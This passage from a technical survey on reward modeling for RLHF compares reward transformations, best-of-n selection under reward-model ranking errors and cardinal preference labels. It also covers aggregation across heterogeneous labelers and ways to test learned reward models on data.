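The transformed reward $u$ rises about as fast as $r$ for responses far below the reference response and levels off near zero for those far above it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, using the raw reward multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by 10, while using the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, or that people would care much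 about the difference.

In Azar and colleagues' terms, this is $\Psi(p) = \log p$ with the reference response as the only opponent. For $\beta = 1$, the table gives the factor by which each $\Psi$ raises the relative probability of the better of two responses.

| Function of the win probability | 1% and 10% | 50% and 90% | 99% and 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (raw Bradley–Terry reward) | 11 | 9 | 10 |
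| Log probability (log-sigmoid) | 10 | 1.8 | 1.01 |
| Probability (IPO) | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.01 |

The log-sigmoid therefore concentrates optimization on avoiding bad responses. It also gives a natural way to combine several rewards. If the judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the log of the probability that the response is good in both respects. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on each criterion, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw log-odds have the same sum, but the transformed rewards favor the balanced response, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects.

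All this requires calibrated gaps as input, so a reward that is only order-preserving won't work. Centering removes the unknown constant for each prompt, but nothing removes an unknown scale. Suppose the developer fits the running example with the exponential loss, which halves every gap, and uses b as the reference response. After the transformation, the a–b gap is 1.35 times the b–c gap, whereas it would be 0.91 times the b–c gap with the correct rewards. The transformation has turned a harmless scale error into an error in the gaps' relative sizes, which tuning $\beta$ can't correct. The developer has to double the rewards before transforming them.

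Wang and colleagues tested the method with 220-million-parameter reward models and the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy, all small by today's standards. They trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data using PPO with several strengths of the KL penalty. The reference value was the 85th percentile of 64 sampled rewards for helpfulness, and the reward of a canned refusal for harmlessness. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at the same KL divergence, and the advantage was large when they combined the two goals. With raw rewards, performance fell at high divergences.

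One of the two measures of helpfulness was how often a response scored above the 85th percentile according to a larger reward model. The transformation optimizes almost exactly this, so some advantage was to be expected. The other measure, in which a language model compared the answers with ordinary samples, doesn't have this problem.

A later result gives less clear support for flattening the top of the scale. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that taking the log of the quantile made QRPO slightly worse. They attribute such differences to the course of training because, in theory, transformations of the quantile that are strictly increasing and finite at 1 lead to the same policy when $\beta$ is small. The forward KL that Zhang and Ba tested stretches the gaps between high rewards, whereas the log-sigmoid shrinks them, yet it also improved results over their basic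 reverse-KL penalty. These experiments don't establish which shape is best.

### Comparing the options on the running example

Setting every method to a KL of 0.77 removes differences in scale and leaves only differences in shape. Best-of-n can't match that value exactly, so its entry is interpolated between n = 5 and n = 6.

| What the optimizer uses | Values for a, b, c | What the data or the reward model must supply | Expected true reward |
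|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3, 1, 0 | gaps up to a common factor | 2.00 |
| Win probability against the reference policy | 0.886, 0.601, 0.385 | preference probabilities | 1.99 |
| Log-sigmoid centered on b | −0.13, −0.69, −1.31 | gaps including their scale | 1.97 |
| Best-of-n | order only | order | 1.82 |
| Quantile | 1, 0.9, 0.6 | order | 1.81 |
| Arbitrary reward with the right order | 2, 1.9, 0 | order | 1.53 |

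The comparison favors the true reward by construction, since Azar et al. and Wang et al. optimize for other goals. The win probability and the log-sigmoid still lose very little. Among the methods that need only the order of the rewards, best-of-n and quantiles do much better than the arbitrary reward, because they replace its meaningless gaps between rewards with ones that the reference policy determines.

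Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derive a formula that helps explain this ranking. If a KL-regularized policy optimizes a proxy reward and has a small divergence $d$ from the reference, the gain in true quality is approximately

$$A\sqrt{d} + B\,d.$$

The coefficient $A$ is $\sqrt2$ times the standard deviation of the true quality times the correlation between the true quality and the proxy, both under the reference policy, so it doesn't depend on the proxy's scale. In the running example, the correlation with the true reward is 0.99 for the win probability, 0.97 for the log-sigmoid, 0.89 for the quantile and 0.82 for the proxy with values 2, 1.9 and 0. This is the same order as in the table.

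Correlation alone is not a reliable guide at larger divergences. The coefficient $B$ depends on the quality of the responses at both ends of the proxy's scale, so two proxies with equal correlations can give different results as optimization gets stronger. Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a divergence of 0.10. They also found that a DPO training run achieved only about half the gain that the exact KL-regularized policy would have achieved at the same divergence, so real results may differ from all the figures above.

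### Errors at the top of the scale

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, but that order must be right among the highest-scoring responses. With 64 samples, the selected response is in the top 1% of the reward model's score distribution 47% of the time. A reward model can be accurate on typical pairs and still rank these top responses incorrectly.

Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly, except that the responses it scores in the top 1% are actually the worst. It still orders 98% of random pairs correctly. Best-of-9 beats a random reference response 82% of the time, but best-of-64 does so only 52% of the time. With a perfect ranking, best-of-64 would win 98.5% of the time. Going from 9 to 64 samples makes the answers worse because the samples are more likely to include one of the misranked responses, which the reward model then scores highest.

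*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves a general bound of this kind. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of random pairs that the reward model misorders. Best-of-n raises a response's probability by a factor of at most n, so it can magnify the effect of misordered pairs by up to about the same factor. Up to constants, its win rate is below any comparison policy's by at most $n\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, plus a term for how much of that policy n samples cannot reach. In the example above, $n\varepsilon$ is already 1.3 at n = 64, so the bound gives no guarantee.

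They also show that no method that only samples and scores can do much better in the worst case, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal for win rate. The result doesn't carry over to expected reward, because a small ordering error may involve the few responses whose true rewards are extreme. A good win rate can then coincide with a large loss in reward.

They propose picking at random from the top fraction of the samples instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In the example, choosing from the top tenth gives a win rate of 86%, and drawing more samples doesn't lower it. Like best-of-n, this rule uses only the order of the scores, so strictly increasing transformations of the reward don't affect it.

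How errors grow among the highest scores depends on the distribution of the errors. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze scores that equal a bounded true reward plus independent noise. With normally distributed noise, drawing more samples for best-of-n never lowers the expected true reward. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, the benefit levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, an extreme score almost always comes from a large error, and the expected true reward falls back to that of a random response. If bad responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-n can do worse than random choice even with normal noise. In simulations of that case, one reward model failed at large n although it ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

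Real reward models did better than these examples might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth of the scale were at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions all involved writing code. On that task, picking the response that the seven-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with picking at random. In a separate test on mathematics problems with 256 answers each, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline for any of four reward models that saw both the question and the answer.

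Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the risky combinations almost as well as a statistic designed for the top of the scale, but the special statistic also indicates how many samples are safe. Choosing a limit on n with half the data raised correctness on the other half by 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations, but by less than one point on average over all 65. The check requires known correct answers, and 32 responses per prompt are too few to reveal errors confined to the top 1%.

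## Deciding whether choice probabilities measure the value to be optimized

So far, "true reward" has meant the number that the choice link converts into a preference probability. A developer may instead want to maximize how much responses benefit the people who use them. A reward model can predict choices perfectly and still misestimate how much better one response is than another for those people.

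Whitfill and Slocum argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that choice probabilities can fail to measure how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer with an obvious spelling error removed, or one with dangerous medical advice replaced by accurate advice. If 99% do in each case, the Bradley–Terry model gives both corrections a reward gap of 4.6, although the medical correction matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum also compare two language models on three prompts. One fixes a medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and the other makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of the other two. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first adds far more value.

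The size of each gap matters when a gain on one prompt requires giving up some value on another, as it does when prompts share a KL budget. Whitfill and Slocum also tracked the loss on each of 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run, and it ended higher than it began on 27% of them. They read this as evidence of trade-offs, though overfitting could also raise some held-out losses.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

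Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a developer with consistent preferences over whole models. It states that no algorithm can always find the developer's favorite feasible model if its only data are labels showing which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2. One developer values the gap on prompt 1 at 3 and the gap on prompt 2 at 1, and so prefers the first model. Another developer has these values reversed and prefers the second. The developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they produce identical datasets. Any algorithm must therefore return the same model to both, and one of them will get the model they don't prefer.

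The proof requires labels without errors. If both developers chose with Bradley–Terry noise, the first would pick the better response 95.3% of the time on prompt 1 and 73.1% on prompt 2, and the second would do the reverse. Their datasets would then differ, and if the choice link were known and the same for all prompts, we could tell from the choice frequencies which model has the higher average reward. Whitfill and Slocum apply their theorem to RLHF and DPO in general, but it doesn't cover this case.

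They also argue against relying on choice frequencies because most datasets have only one label per pair. A reward model can still learn from similar pairs, though. They further argue that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of values across a dataset, whereas the values they collected are more peaked and have thinner tails. The model doesn't imply this. Its logistic distribution describes the noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, while the spread of value gaps across a dataset depends on which responses the developer chose to compare.

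The spelling example is a stronger objection because it challenges the assumption of a common link. Labelers may agree about a spelling error because it is easy to see, not because it matters much.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. They hired five labelers, who gave such values for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The labelers reported that this took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. They did not actually pay these amounts, and they gave some values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money.

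To put the labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's values by their standard deviation. They then fit the reward by minimizing

$$\big(r(y') - r(y) - w\big)^2,$$

where $w$ is the stated value of replacing $y$ with $y'$. Their version of DPO, called CDPO, uses the policy's log-ratios in place of the rewards. If the stated values are proportional to true value, this recovers the reward gaps with enough data and needs no choice link.

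On held-out pairs, CDPO's reward gaps predicted the stated values with 56% lower mean squared error than DPO's. The comparison favors CDPO because it was trained on stated values with squared error, while DPO received only the winner of each pair.

Scale alone could produce a difference this large. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the stated values to match the standard deviation of Bradley–Terry values, but equal spread doesn't minimize squared error. Regression lowers the error by shrinking uncertain predictions toward zero. Suppose both models' gaps have a correlation of $\rho$ with the stated values, whose mean square is $s^2$. If DPO's gaps are as spread out as the stated values, its error is $2(1-\rho)s^2$, while a regression model with the best scale has an error of $(1-\rho^2)s^2$. At $\rho = 0.3$, the regression model's error is 35% lower, even though the correlation is the same. If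 DPO's gaps were 1.4 times as spread out, it would be 57% lower.

A fairer test would multiply each model's predicted gaps by the best factor for that model, estimated on separate data, and would include a baseline that predicts no difference for any pair. Another option is a measure that ignores scale, such as the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, which Kaufmann and colleagues propose. Over the three pairs of the running example, this correlation is 0.87 for the hinge loss's rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and 0.05 for rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0.

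An even better test would score both methods on a kind of judgment that neither trained on, as one of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments does. They took two models that differed on three prompts and asked labelers which model they preferred as a whole. CDPO put more weight on the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases.

This is their best evidence that stated values help, but they tried several designs in pilots and expanded this one because its results looked promising. If the same person gave both the values and the overall verdict, a wish to be consistent would also have helped CDPO. The experiment also doesn't compare stated values with choice frequencies, because DPO can do little more than count wins when each prompt has only one label.

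In a simulation, a reward model supplied exact gaps to CDPO and only the winners to DPO. CDPO's policy earned 50% more reward. This shows the benefit of knowing the gaps exactly, but it doesn't show that asking people for them helps. The table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the human labels. The first four rows show how often each method ranked held-out pairs correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which pairs differed in substance and which in style.

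| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on substance and worse on style, as intended. But both methods were close to guessing overall, and the results changed a lot with $\beta$. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly, which is worse than chance.

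### Groups with different intensities

Pooling many people's choices creates another problem, even if each person's choice probabilities measure value perfectly. Suppose the goal is average welfare, the average of everyone's rewards. The table shows two populations that would each produce the data of the running example.

| Population | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population: everyone | 3 | 1 | 0 |
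| Second population: 80% of people | 4.10 | 2.36 | 0 |
| Second population: 20% of people | 1.57 | −12 | 0 |
| Second population: average | 3.60 | −0.51 | 0 |

Everyone in both populations follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same noise. In each population, a beats b 88.1% of the time, b beats c 73.1% and a beats c 95.3%. But b is better than c for everyone in the first population, while c has the higher average welfare in the second because a minority finds b very bad. More labels of the same kind can't reveal which population produced the data. The check for misfit doesn't detect a problem either, because the log-odds of a over b and b over c sum to those of a over c.

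On these data, the logistic loss gives rewards of 3, 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the resulting policy answers b 24% of the time, but the best policy for the second population does so 4% of the time. The regularized objective, measured by average welfare, is 0.27 below its maximum, although the reward model predicts every preference probability correctly.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the exact condition for avoiding this. Unless the choice link is linear, win probabilities can't reliably identify the response with the higher average welfare, even when there are only two responses. To see why linearity matters, suppose half the people have a reward gap of $x+h$ and half have a gap of $x-h$. The average gap is $x$, and the win rate is

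$$\tfrac12 F(x+h) + \tfrac12 F(x-h).$$

This equals $F(x)$ for all $x$ and $h$ only if $F$ is a straight line. The logistic function flattens out, so a person who hates a response counts for little more in the win rate than one who dislikes it. With the linear link $F(x) = (1+x)/2$, the win rate would depend only on the average gap, and the squared loss would recover average welfare. That link gives valid probabilities only if nobody's gap is larger than 1 in absolute value.

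Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a similar impossibility for any continuous choice link. In any population, multiplying everyone's rewards by 100 and then adding people who are indifferent between all responses until they make up 99% of the total leaves the average rewards unchanged but brings every win rate within half a percentage point of 50%. Win rates can therefore be close to 50% whatever the welfare ranking.

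How much this can cost depends on how strongly people can feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, limit each person's rewards to between 0 and 1 and let people choose with the link $\sigma(\eta x)$. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average reward exceeds the method's own by a factor that approaches

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

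as the number of responses grows. At $\eta = 1$ the factor is 1.08, because the logistic function is nearly straight over the range of possible gaps. At $\eta = 5$ it is 2.5. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparison, meets this bound. RLHF can do much worse, particularly with a limit on the KL divergence.

These are worst cases, and evidence on real populations is harder to interpret. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators disagreed about the better response in about 39%, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. But disagreement doesn't prove that people have different values, because two labelers with the same rewards of 1 for b and 0 for c would also disagree 39% of the time from noise alone.

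Recording which labels come from the same person helps. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mix of types in a population, under suitable assumptions about its structure. Shirali and colleagues use a panel with one member of each type, where all types are equally common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a unanimous panel prefers the first response equal the sum of its members' reward gaps. Training only on unanimous panels therefore recovers the average reward.

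This approach wastes most of the data. For the second population in the table, a panel would need four people from the majority and one from the minority, and it would agree about b and c only once in about 17,000 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no DPO-style loss that uses the panels that disagree is guaranteed to find the right policy. They suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which avoids this waste.

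### When noise does measure intensity

Defenders of choice frequencies can appeal to a random-utility model, in which a person's impression of each response is its true value plus a random error, and the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the errors have the same distribution in every comparison, more consistent choices indicate a stronger preference. Gölz and colleagues accept this for a single person who repeats each comparison often enough.

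Large gaps would still be hard to measure. A gap of 5 produces a reversal about once in 149 comparisons and a gap of 10 about once in 22,000, so an ordinary-sized dataset could hardly distinguish them. It matters more whether the errors are equally large for spelling and for medicine.

To find out, researchers could ask the same people to judge the same pairs several times, far enough apart that they don't remember their earlier answers. This would separate each person's noise from disagreement between people. The researchers would then need a measure of value that doesn't rely on choice frequencies, such as asking whether someone would rather have one answer corrected for certain or another corrected with a probability of one half. If the random-utility model is right and the link is logistic, a correction that a person chooses 88% of the time should be worth twice as much as one chosen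 73% of the time, on every topic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives another reason to repeat the questions, since some labels may not reflect any stable preference.

Response times might provide some of this information more easily. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations at an average rate $v$, the difference in utility. The person chooses when the total reaches $+b$ or $-b$. The probability of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2bv)$, so choices alone determine only the product $bv$ and can't distinguish a cautious labeler (large $b$) from one with a strong preference (large $|v|$).

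The average response time, $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$, can separate the two. With $b=1$ and $v=1$, a labeler picks the better response 88.1% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. A labeler with $b=2$ and $v=0.5$ picks the better response equally often but takes four times as long. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each choice from its response time, so that the weighted choices average to the population's mean utility difference. This works even when each person makes only one choice, as long as everyone has the same $b$.

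Their test on real data used 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Preferences estimated from choices and response times had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone. However, they computed the target by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, which assumes that those choices measure intensity. Response times may not solve the spelling problem either. People can spot a spelling error at a glance, while a medical error may take time to recognize, so the model could rate the spelling correction as more valuable.

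### Ratings of preference strength

A simpler option is to ask labelers whether the winner is slightly better, better or much better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings, coded 1, 2 and 3, usually from three to five people per pair. Agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Keeping only the three most similar ratings for each pair, and dropping pairs where even these differed widely, raised the kappa to 0.84.

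This kind of filtering can remove information needed to calculate average welfare. If three people find the first response slightly better and a fourth finds it much worse, keeping only the three most similar ratings excludes the fourth person's. The remaining ratings slightly favor the first response, although all four average to zero.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories, for three ways of training on the filtered data. All the models started from the same point. Here $z$ is the winner's lead in score and $m$ is the strength rating.

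| Loss | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | 91.5% |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(z-m)$ | 91.5% |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(z)$ | 92.7% |

Weighting comparisons by the ratings helped, but using the ratings to set margins did not. RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, so the results don't show whether any of the losses recovered the right gaps between scores.

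The scaled loss moves the reward toward average welfare in the two-group example. Suppose that in every choice between b and c, the majority rates its preference as slight and the minority rates its preference as strong. For this pair alone, the best score difference falls from 1 to 0.09. It doesn't reach the true average of −0.51 because the minority can't express how bad it finds b on a scale that ends at 3.

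The numbers on such scales are also somewhat arbitrary. Whitfill and Slocum object that a rating of 5 out of 5 needn't mean five times as much as a rating of 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts strength ratings into equally spaced margins by default, but this spacing is a convention rather than something measured. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead labels each response as good, normal or bad, which gives different prompts a common but coarse scale. Adding these labels changed the average score on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size.

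Asking labelers which of two preferences is stronger avoids numbers altogether. If the preferences concern different prompts, the answer would distinguish the two developers in the impossibility proof, since one would name prompt 1 and the other prompt 2. As with an unknown choice link, the order of the gaps can be enough to determine the policy for a given KL budget.

The wording of the question matters, though. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) has a language model make these judgments and tells it that a preference is weak if the two responses are very similar. Two medical answers that differ only by one digit in a dose are very similar, but choosing the wrong one could be fatal.

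## Testing a loss on data

The calculations so far mostly assumed unlimited labels and exact minimization. Real training has neither, so a developer also has to test what a reward model has learned. The four tests below are ordered from least to most resource-intensive, and each can reveal errors that the earlier ones miss.

| Test | What it measures | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | how often the winner has the higher score | wrong order |
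| Calibration | whether predicted probabilities match win rates | wrong scale, and some shape errors |
| Triples | whether converted win rates add up across three responses | a loss link that doesn't match the labelers, or preferences that no reward can represent |
| Policies at equal KL | the true reward that each loss's policy earns | gaps distorted enough to change the policy |

### Accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs

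Low accuracy on held-out comparisons means that the order is wrong, and a developer who sees it can skip the other tests. But the highest achievable accuracy is rarely 100%. In the running example, even the true reward agrees with only 85.5% of labels. A developer with repeated labels on the same pairs can estimate this ceiling, or count agreement with the majority label instead.

The test pairs should resemble what the policy will produce. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model trained only on the policy's responses correctly ordered 66.0% of pairs of policy responses and 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs. The model trained only on UltraFeedback correctly ordered 58.7% and 76.2%, respectively, so which model looks better depends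 on the test pairs.

To check calibration, we convert each score difference into a probability with the loss's link function and sort the comparisons into about ten groups by predicted probability. A reliability curve plots each group's observed win rate against its average predicted probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by group size.

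Doubling every score makes the predicted probabilities wrong without changing accuracy. The rewards 6, 2, 0 rank the responses in the same order as 3, 1, 0, so accuracy stays at 85.5%. But under the logistic link, the predicted probability that b beats c is now 88%, when the true probability is 73%, and the predicted probability that a beats b is 98%, when the true probability is 88%.

The table below gives the log score, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeler's actual choice. Lower is better. The fourth column gives the log score after multiplying all rewards by the single factor that lowers the score most.

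| Rewards of a, b, c | Accuracy | Log score | Log score after rescaling | True reward at a KL of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 85.5% | 0.379 | 0.379 | 2.00 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 85.5% | 0.482 | 0.379 | 2.00 |
| 2, 1, 0 (hinge) | 85.5% | 0.412 | 0.392 | 1.98 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 85.5% | 0.509 | 0.508 | 1.53 |

The raw log score ranks the doubled rewards below the hinge loss's rewards, even though the doubled rewards lead to the optimal policy once the developer has tuned $\beta$. Rescaling the rewards removes the error in their scale but not the error in their shape. The developer should choose the scaling factor on one half of the held-out data and compute the score on the other half. The score for a proper loss should also use that loss's own link. For example, the exponential loss's rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 have a log score of 0.438 under the logistic link and 0.379 under the correct link,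 $\sigma(2v)$.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, can replace the log score and penalizes confident mistakes less. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper on models that grade steps of reasoning, notes that the Brier score usually stays above zero even with perfect calibration. The true rewards in the example have a Brier score of 0.116, entirely because labelers are inconsistent. With repeated labels, one can estimate this minimum and how far a model's score exceeds it.

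ECE can be zero for bad models as well as good ones. The same paper warns that a model can achieve this by returning the average outcome for every input. For example, a reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every comparison. If the order within pairs is random, the first response wins half the time, so the ECE is zero, but the log score is a poor 0.693.

A reliability curve can also hide errors that cancel. If we multiply the hinge loss's rewards by 1.45, they predict an 81% win rate for a over b and for b over c. The true rates are 88% and 73%, which average 80.6%, so the curve looks almost perfect. The error changes the log score, but distinguishing 0.392 from 0.379 at two standard errors would take about 640 held-out comparisons. Repeated labels show the error more directly because the two pairs appear as separate points.

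*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always stores the preferred item second, so its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this problem by entering each comparison twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

Recent studies find that accurate reward models also tend to be well calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which models pick the best of four responses. Models with higher overall scores tended to have lower expected calibration error (ECE), and the correlation was strong but not perfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports results on the original RewardBench,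 where its 32-billion-parameter baseline had an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 26.7%, while its best model reached 90.9% and 5.2%.

These figures don't measure how well a reward model recovers preference probabilities. Each benchmark question has one right answer, so a model that correctly predicts that 73% of labelers choose it would look underconfident. The ECE also mixes errors in scale with errors in shape unless one rescales first. Neither study shows whether better calibration gives a better policy, which Thies and colleagues leave to future work.

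### Consistency across triples

Each response's fitted reward is a single number, so the gaps between fitted rewards always add up across three responses. This test therefore has to use the labels themselves. We collect many labels for each of the three pairs, convert each pair's win rate to a reward gap with the inverse of the loss's link, and check whether the two smaller gaps sum to the largest.

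With 100 labels per pair in the running example, the squared loss visibly fails the check, since its two shorter gaps add up to 0.32 more than the longest, with a standard error of 0.12. The logistic loss passes on average, but its standard error is 0.61 because the log-odds of a lopsided pair are hard to estimate. A developer would therefore need many triples to detect a moderate departure from the Bradley–Terry model.

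An easier check is to train a second model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner directly, without having to give each response its own score. If its held-out log score is clearly better than the reward model's, the constraint of one score per response is probably distorting the reward.

Thies and colleagues observed a similar result outside language modeling, on two datasets of rankings. Separate classifiers for each pair of items gave well-calibrated probabilities, but fitting one score per item to those probabilities made the calibration poor. The researchers attribute this to how the method breaks full rankings into pairs.

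### Policies at the same KL divergence

The last test trains a policy for each loss at several values of $\beta$ and plots true reward against KL divergence. Comparing the curves at the same divergence removes the effect of scale errors and leaves the shape errors that affect the policy.

With DPO-style training, the developer has to measure the KL divergence from the reference policy, because $\beta$ does not determine it. Tang and colleagues show that near the reference policy, these losses penalize changes in the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence depends on the responses the policy generates. In their experiments, the penalty and the divergence moved together while the policy stayed close to the reference, but less so after it had moved away.

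True reward is also hard to observe, so researchers often use a large reward model instead, both to label the training pairs and to score the final policies. The common alternative, a win rate, can hide the effect of distorted gaps. At a KL of 0.77, the policy for the rewards 3, 1, 0 would beat the reference policy 73.0% of the time, and the policy for 2, 1.9, 0 would beat it 67.4%. Confirming that difference at two standard errors would take about 530 judged prompts per policy. The hinge loss's policy also wins 73.0% of the time, so a win rate could not distinguish it from the optimal policy.

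Tang and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2024. They trained summarization models with six losses and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For each loss, they varied $\beta$ and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000. Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew, and the curves looked similar for all six losses. But the best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared and squared hinge losses and closer to 10 for most of the others.

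They also derive a rough measure of how strongly a loss holds the policy near the reference at a given $\beta$, namely the loss's curvature at zero divided by the size of its slope there. The measure is 1 for the squared loss, 0.5 for the logistic loss, and 0 for the sigmoid and ramp losses, so the last two would probably let the policy move further at the same $\beta$. This matters for the next experiments, which compare these four losses at one $\beta$.

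### Symmetric losses on digits and language models

Nishimori and colleagues first tested their symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, using each digit's value as its true reward. They generated Bradley–Terry labels for 10,000 training pairs, trained a small image network for 100 passes over the data, and counted how often it gave the larger digit the higher score in 1,000 test pairs. The table gives averages over five runs.

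| Labels flipped | Ramp | Sigmoid | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 91.2% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| 30% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% |

The labels in the first row already contain noise. With Bradley–Terry labels, about 8.6% favor the smaller digit before anyone adds flips.

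The ramp and sigmoid losses clearly do better, most likely because the network trained with the logistic loss memorized wrong labels. The logistic penalty for contradicting a label keeps growing with the score difference, which pushes the network to fit every label, while the ramp and sigmoid penalties level off. The difference probably doesn't come from the order of the losses' minimizers. The pairs were random, so with unlimited data the logistic loss would rank the digits correctly even with 40% of labels flipped, and its fall to 58.3% must come from limited data and training. Stopping the training earlier might have narrowed the difference.

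Nishimori and colleagues report only accuracy. Because the true gaps between digits are known, they could also have measured how well each loss recovers those gaps.

The language-model test used Llama 3.2 3B, trained on 20,000 comparisons from either Anthropic's dataset of human preferences or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer was more helpful than a reference answer. The last row of the table is for a combination of the logistic and sigmoid losses, which an earlier method called ROPO also uses.

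| Loss | Anthropic, no added flips | Anthropic, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Logistic and sigmoid | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO in all four columns, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points. But $\beta$ was 0.1 throughout, and the win rates are reported without KL divergences, so the results don't separate the effect of the loss's scale from the effect of its shape.

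Label flips make the mixing worse. If 40% of labels flip in the running example, a beats b in only 57.6% of the recorded comparisons. The logistic loss's best score difference for that pair shrinks from 2 to 0.31, so at a fixed $\beta$ its policy would stay much closer to the reference. Lowering $\beta$ would partly offset this. The sigmoid loss's advantage under noise may therefore come from not lowering $\beta$ for the logistic loss as well as from real robustness. The reported uncertainty is also too small, because the ten random seeds varied only answer generation, not training.

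### Bradley–Terry rewards against classifiers

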